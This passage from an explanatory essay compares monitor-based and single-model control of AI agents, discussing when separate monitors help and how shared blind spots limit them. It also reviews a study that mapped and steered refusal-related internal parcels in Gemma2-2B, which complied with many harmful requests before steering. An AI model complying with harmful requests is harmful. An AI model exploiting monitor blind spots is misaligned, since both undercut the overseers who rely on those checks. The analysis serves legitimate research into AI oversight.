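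AI engineers face a practical version of the regress. A language model used as a monitor can fail, and so can a second model monitoring the first. Engineers can stop the chain by relying on something other than another language model. Claude Code's auto mode turns to a human after repeated refusals, and the Modular Agentic Planner's Monitor worked from exact, human-written rules.

### One model that checks itself

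The planner had a separate module to check its moves, and it made illegal moves only when that module was missing. A reasoning model has no such module and uses the same weights for the work and the check. It writes out its steps before it answers and may catch a mistake on the way. This can be very effective. In Hao's card-sorting experiment, models that failed when they answered directly did about as well as people once they could reason, although no second model told them that the rule had changed.

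Whether a reasoning model also needs an outside monitor depends on what the monitor would have that the model lacks.

| What is separate | Example | Problem it can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| The context | The same model reviews its code in a new conversation | Leniency towards its own work |
| The weights | A model with different training reviews the code | Mistakes the two models don't share |
| The power to act | Program code blocks a command after a bad verdict | An agent that notices a danger and carries on |

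Long reasoning gives a model more chances to notice a problem, but the same model still decides what to do about it, so long reasoning does not provide a separate supervisor. Using a supervisor with different weights is only a partial remedy, because different models often have the same blind spots.

A fair test of the two designs would give them the same amount of computation. The full planner solved more puzzles than GPT-4 alone, but it also called the model dozens of times per puzzle. GPT-4 could have used that computation to write a much longer solution, or to produce many solutions and pick the most common. If that had worked as well as the planner, the gain would have come from the extra computation, not the modules. Removing the Monitor doesn't separate these two effects, because it also removes the Monitor's computation. The single model should also get the Monitor's rules and worked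 examples, so that the only difference is whether the checking happens in a separate call.

### Control inside a single model

A model built without separate modules may still develop specialised parts in training. Sun, Lu and colleagues mapped such parts in three language models in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (July 2026). Most of their analysis concerns Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google.

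The researchers first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. They then grouped the features that responded to similar tasks into 270 "parcels", a term borrowed from maps of the brain, and described each parcel's function. A parcel can include features from layers that aren't adjacent. For example, the features of one that detects contradictions came from layers 4 to 7, 11, 13 and 15. When the researchers altered a parcel's activity, the model's output tended to change as expected from the parcel's description.

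Sun, Lu and colleagues used the map to compare cases where the model refused harmful requests with cases where it complied. Parcels for legal and moral evaluation and for refusal were more active when the model refused, while parcels for planning and concrete action were more active when it complied. They conclude that when the model complied, it had recognised the harmful content but failed to control its response.

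The activity alone is weak evidence for this, because refusals and harmful answers contain different words. Refusals often mention law or ethics, and harmful answers often give instructions, so some parcels may have been reacting to the text as the model wrote it. This could also partly explain why a detector based on the map separated the two almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99).

The steering experiment is more convincing because it changed what the model did. Adjusting the parcels that the map had identified raised Gemma2-2B's refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 38.3% to 98.6%. Steering made little difference where a model already refused nearly everything. The result shows that those parcels can control refusal, but not that the model's judgement improved, since a model that refused every request would score 100%. Giving the steered model harmless requests that merely sound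 dangerous would test its judgement.

False answers had more than one cause. On questions that invite a common misconception, a fact-checking parcel was more active when the answer was true, and parcels that retrieve information about countries and celebrities were more active when it was false. This pattern looks like a failure of built-in checking. On plain factual questions, false answers were associated with poor coordination among the retrieval parcels, which does not look like a checking failure.

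The researchers also compared their map with the human brain. In the right frontoparietal network, which takes part in control, similarities among brain areas correlated at 0.77 with similarities among the matching parcels. But the comparison used written descriptions of what each area and parcel does, so it shows only that the descriptions have a similar structure. Two systems could share that structure and still work quite differently.

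The steering result is closer to Ruh and colleagues' compromise than to either side of the original dispute. Gemma2-2B has no separate supervisor, but some of its parts affect control enough that steering them changes how often it refuses. A model without a monitor module may therefore still have control of its own, and a selective failure of control doesn't show that a model has such a module.

### If the brain's supervisor is distributed

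Even if human control is also spread through the network that produces routine action, several predictions from neuropsychology would still hold, because they depend on competition between actions and not on what biases that competition. An agent should be most likely to slip where an unusual procedure departs from a common one, and the risk should increase with how often it has practised the common one. Removing the misleading cue should make slips less likely. Niki and colleagues cite evidence that people make fewer errors in everyday tasks when the objects they need are set out for them. Theories with and without a separate supervisor can both explain this.

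The interruption experiment could be adapted as a further test for AI agents. An engineer could insert an irrelevant message into an agent's context, either halfway through one part of a task or just before the next part begins. If the agent keeps track of its place in a task as people seem to, the earlier message should cause more errors at the transition. If recent text has more influence on the agent, the later message should cause more. An agent that can look back at a clear record of its steps may not be affected by either message.

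If control and routine behavior share the same connections, damage can't remove the supervisor and leave the routines as they were. Engineers therefore couldn't use studies of patients with frontal lobe damage to predict what a base agent will do without its monitor. Adding a monitor to an agent would be more like assigning a patient a carer than restoring what the patient had lost.

The separate steps of supervision would also be harder to find. When noise makes Botvinick and Plaut's network lose the record of having added sugar, the same change in its hidden-layer activity makes it reach for the sugar again. The network never detects the mistake and then fails to act on it, so it has no monitoring-control gap.

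Some card-sorting patients say that a choice is wrong while they are making it, which limits how far the distributed account can go. The coffee network could never do this because it has only one output. In those patients, whatever produces the comment must be at least partly independent of whatever moves the hand, even if neither is a supervisor.
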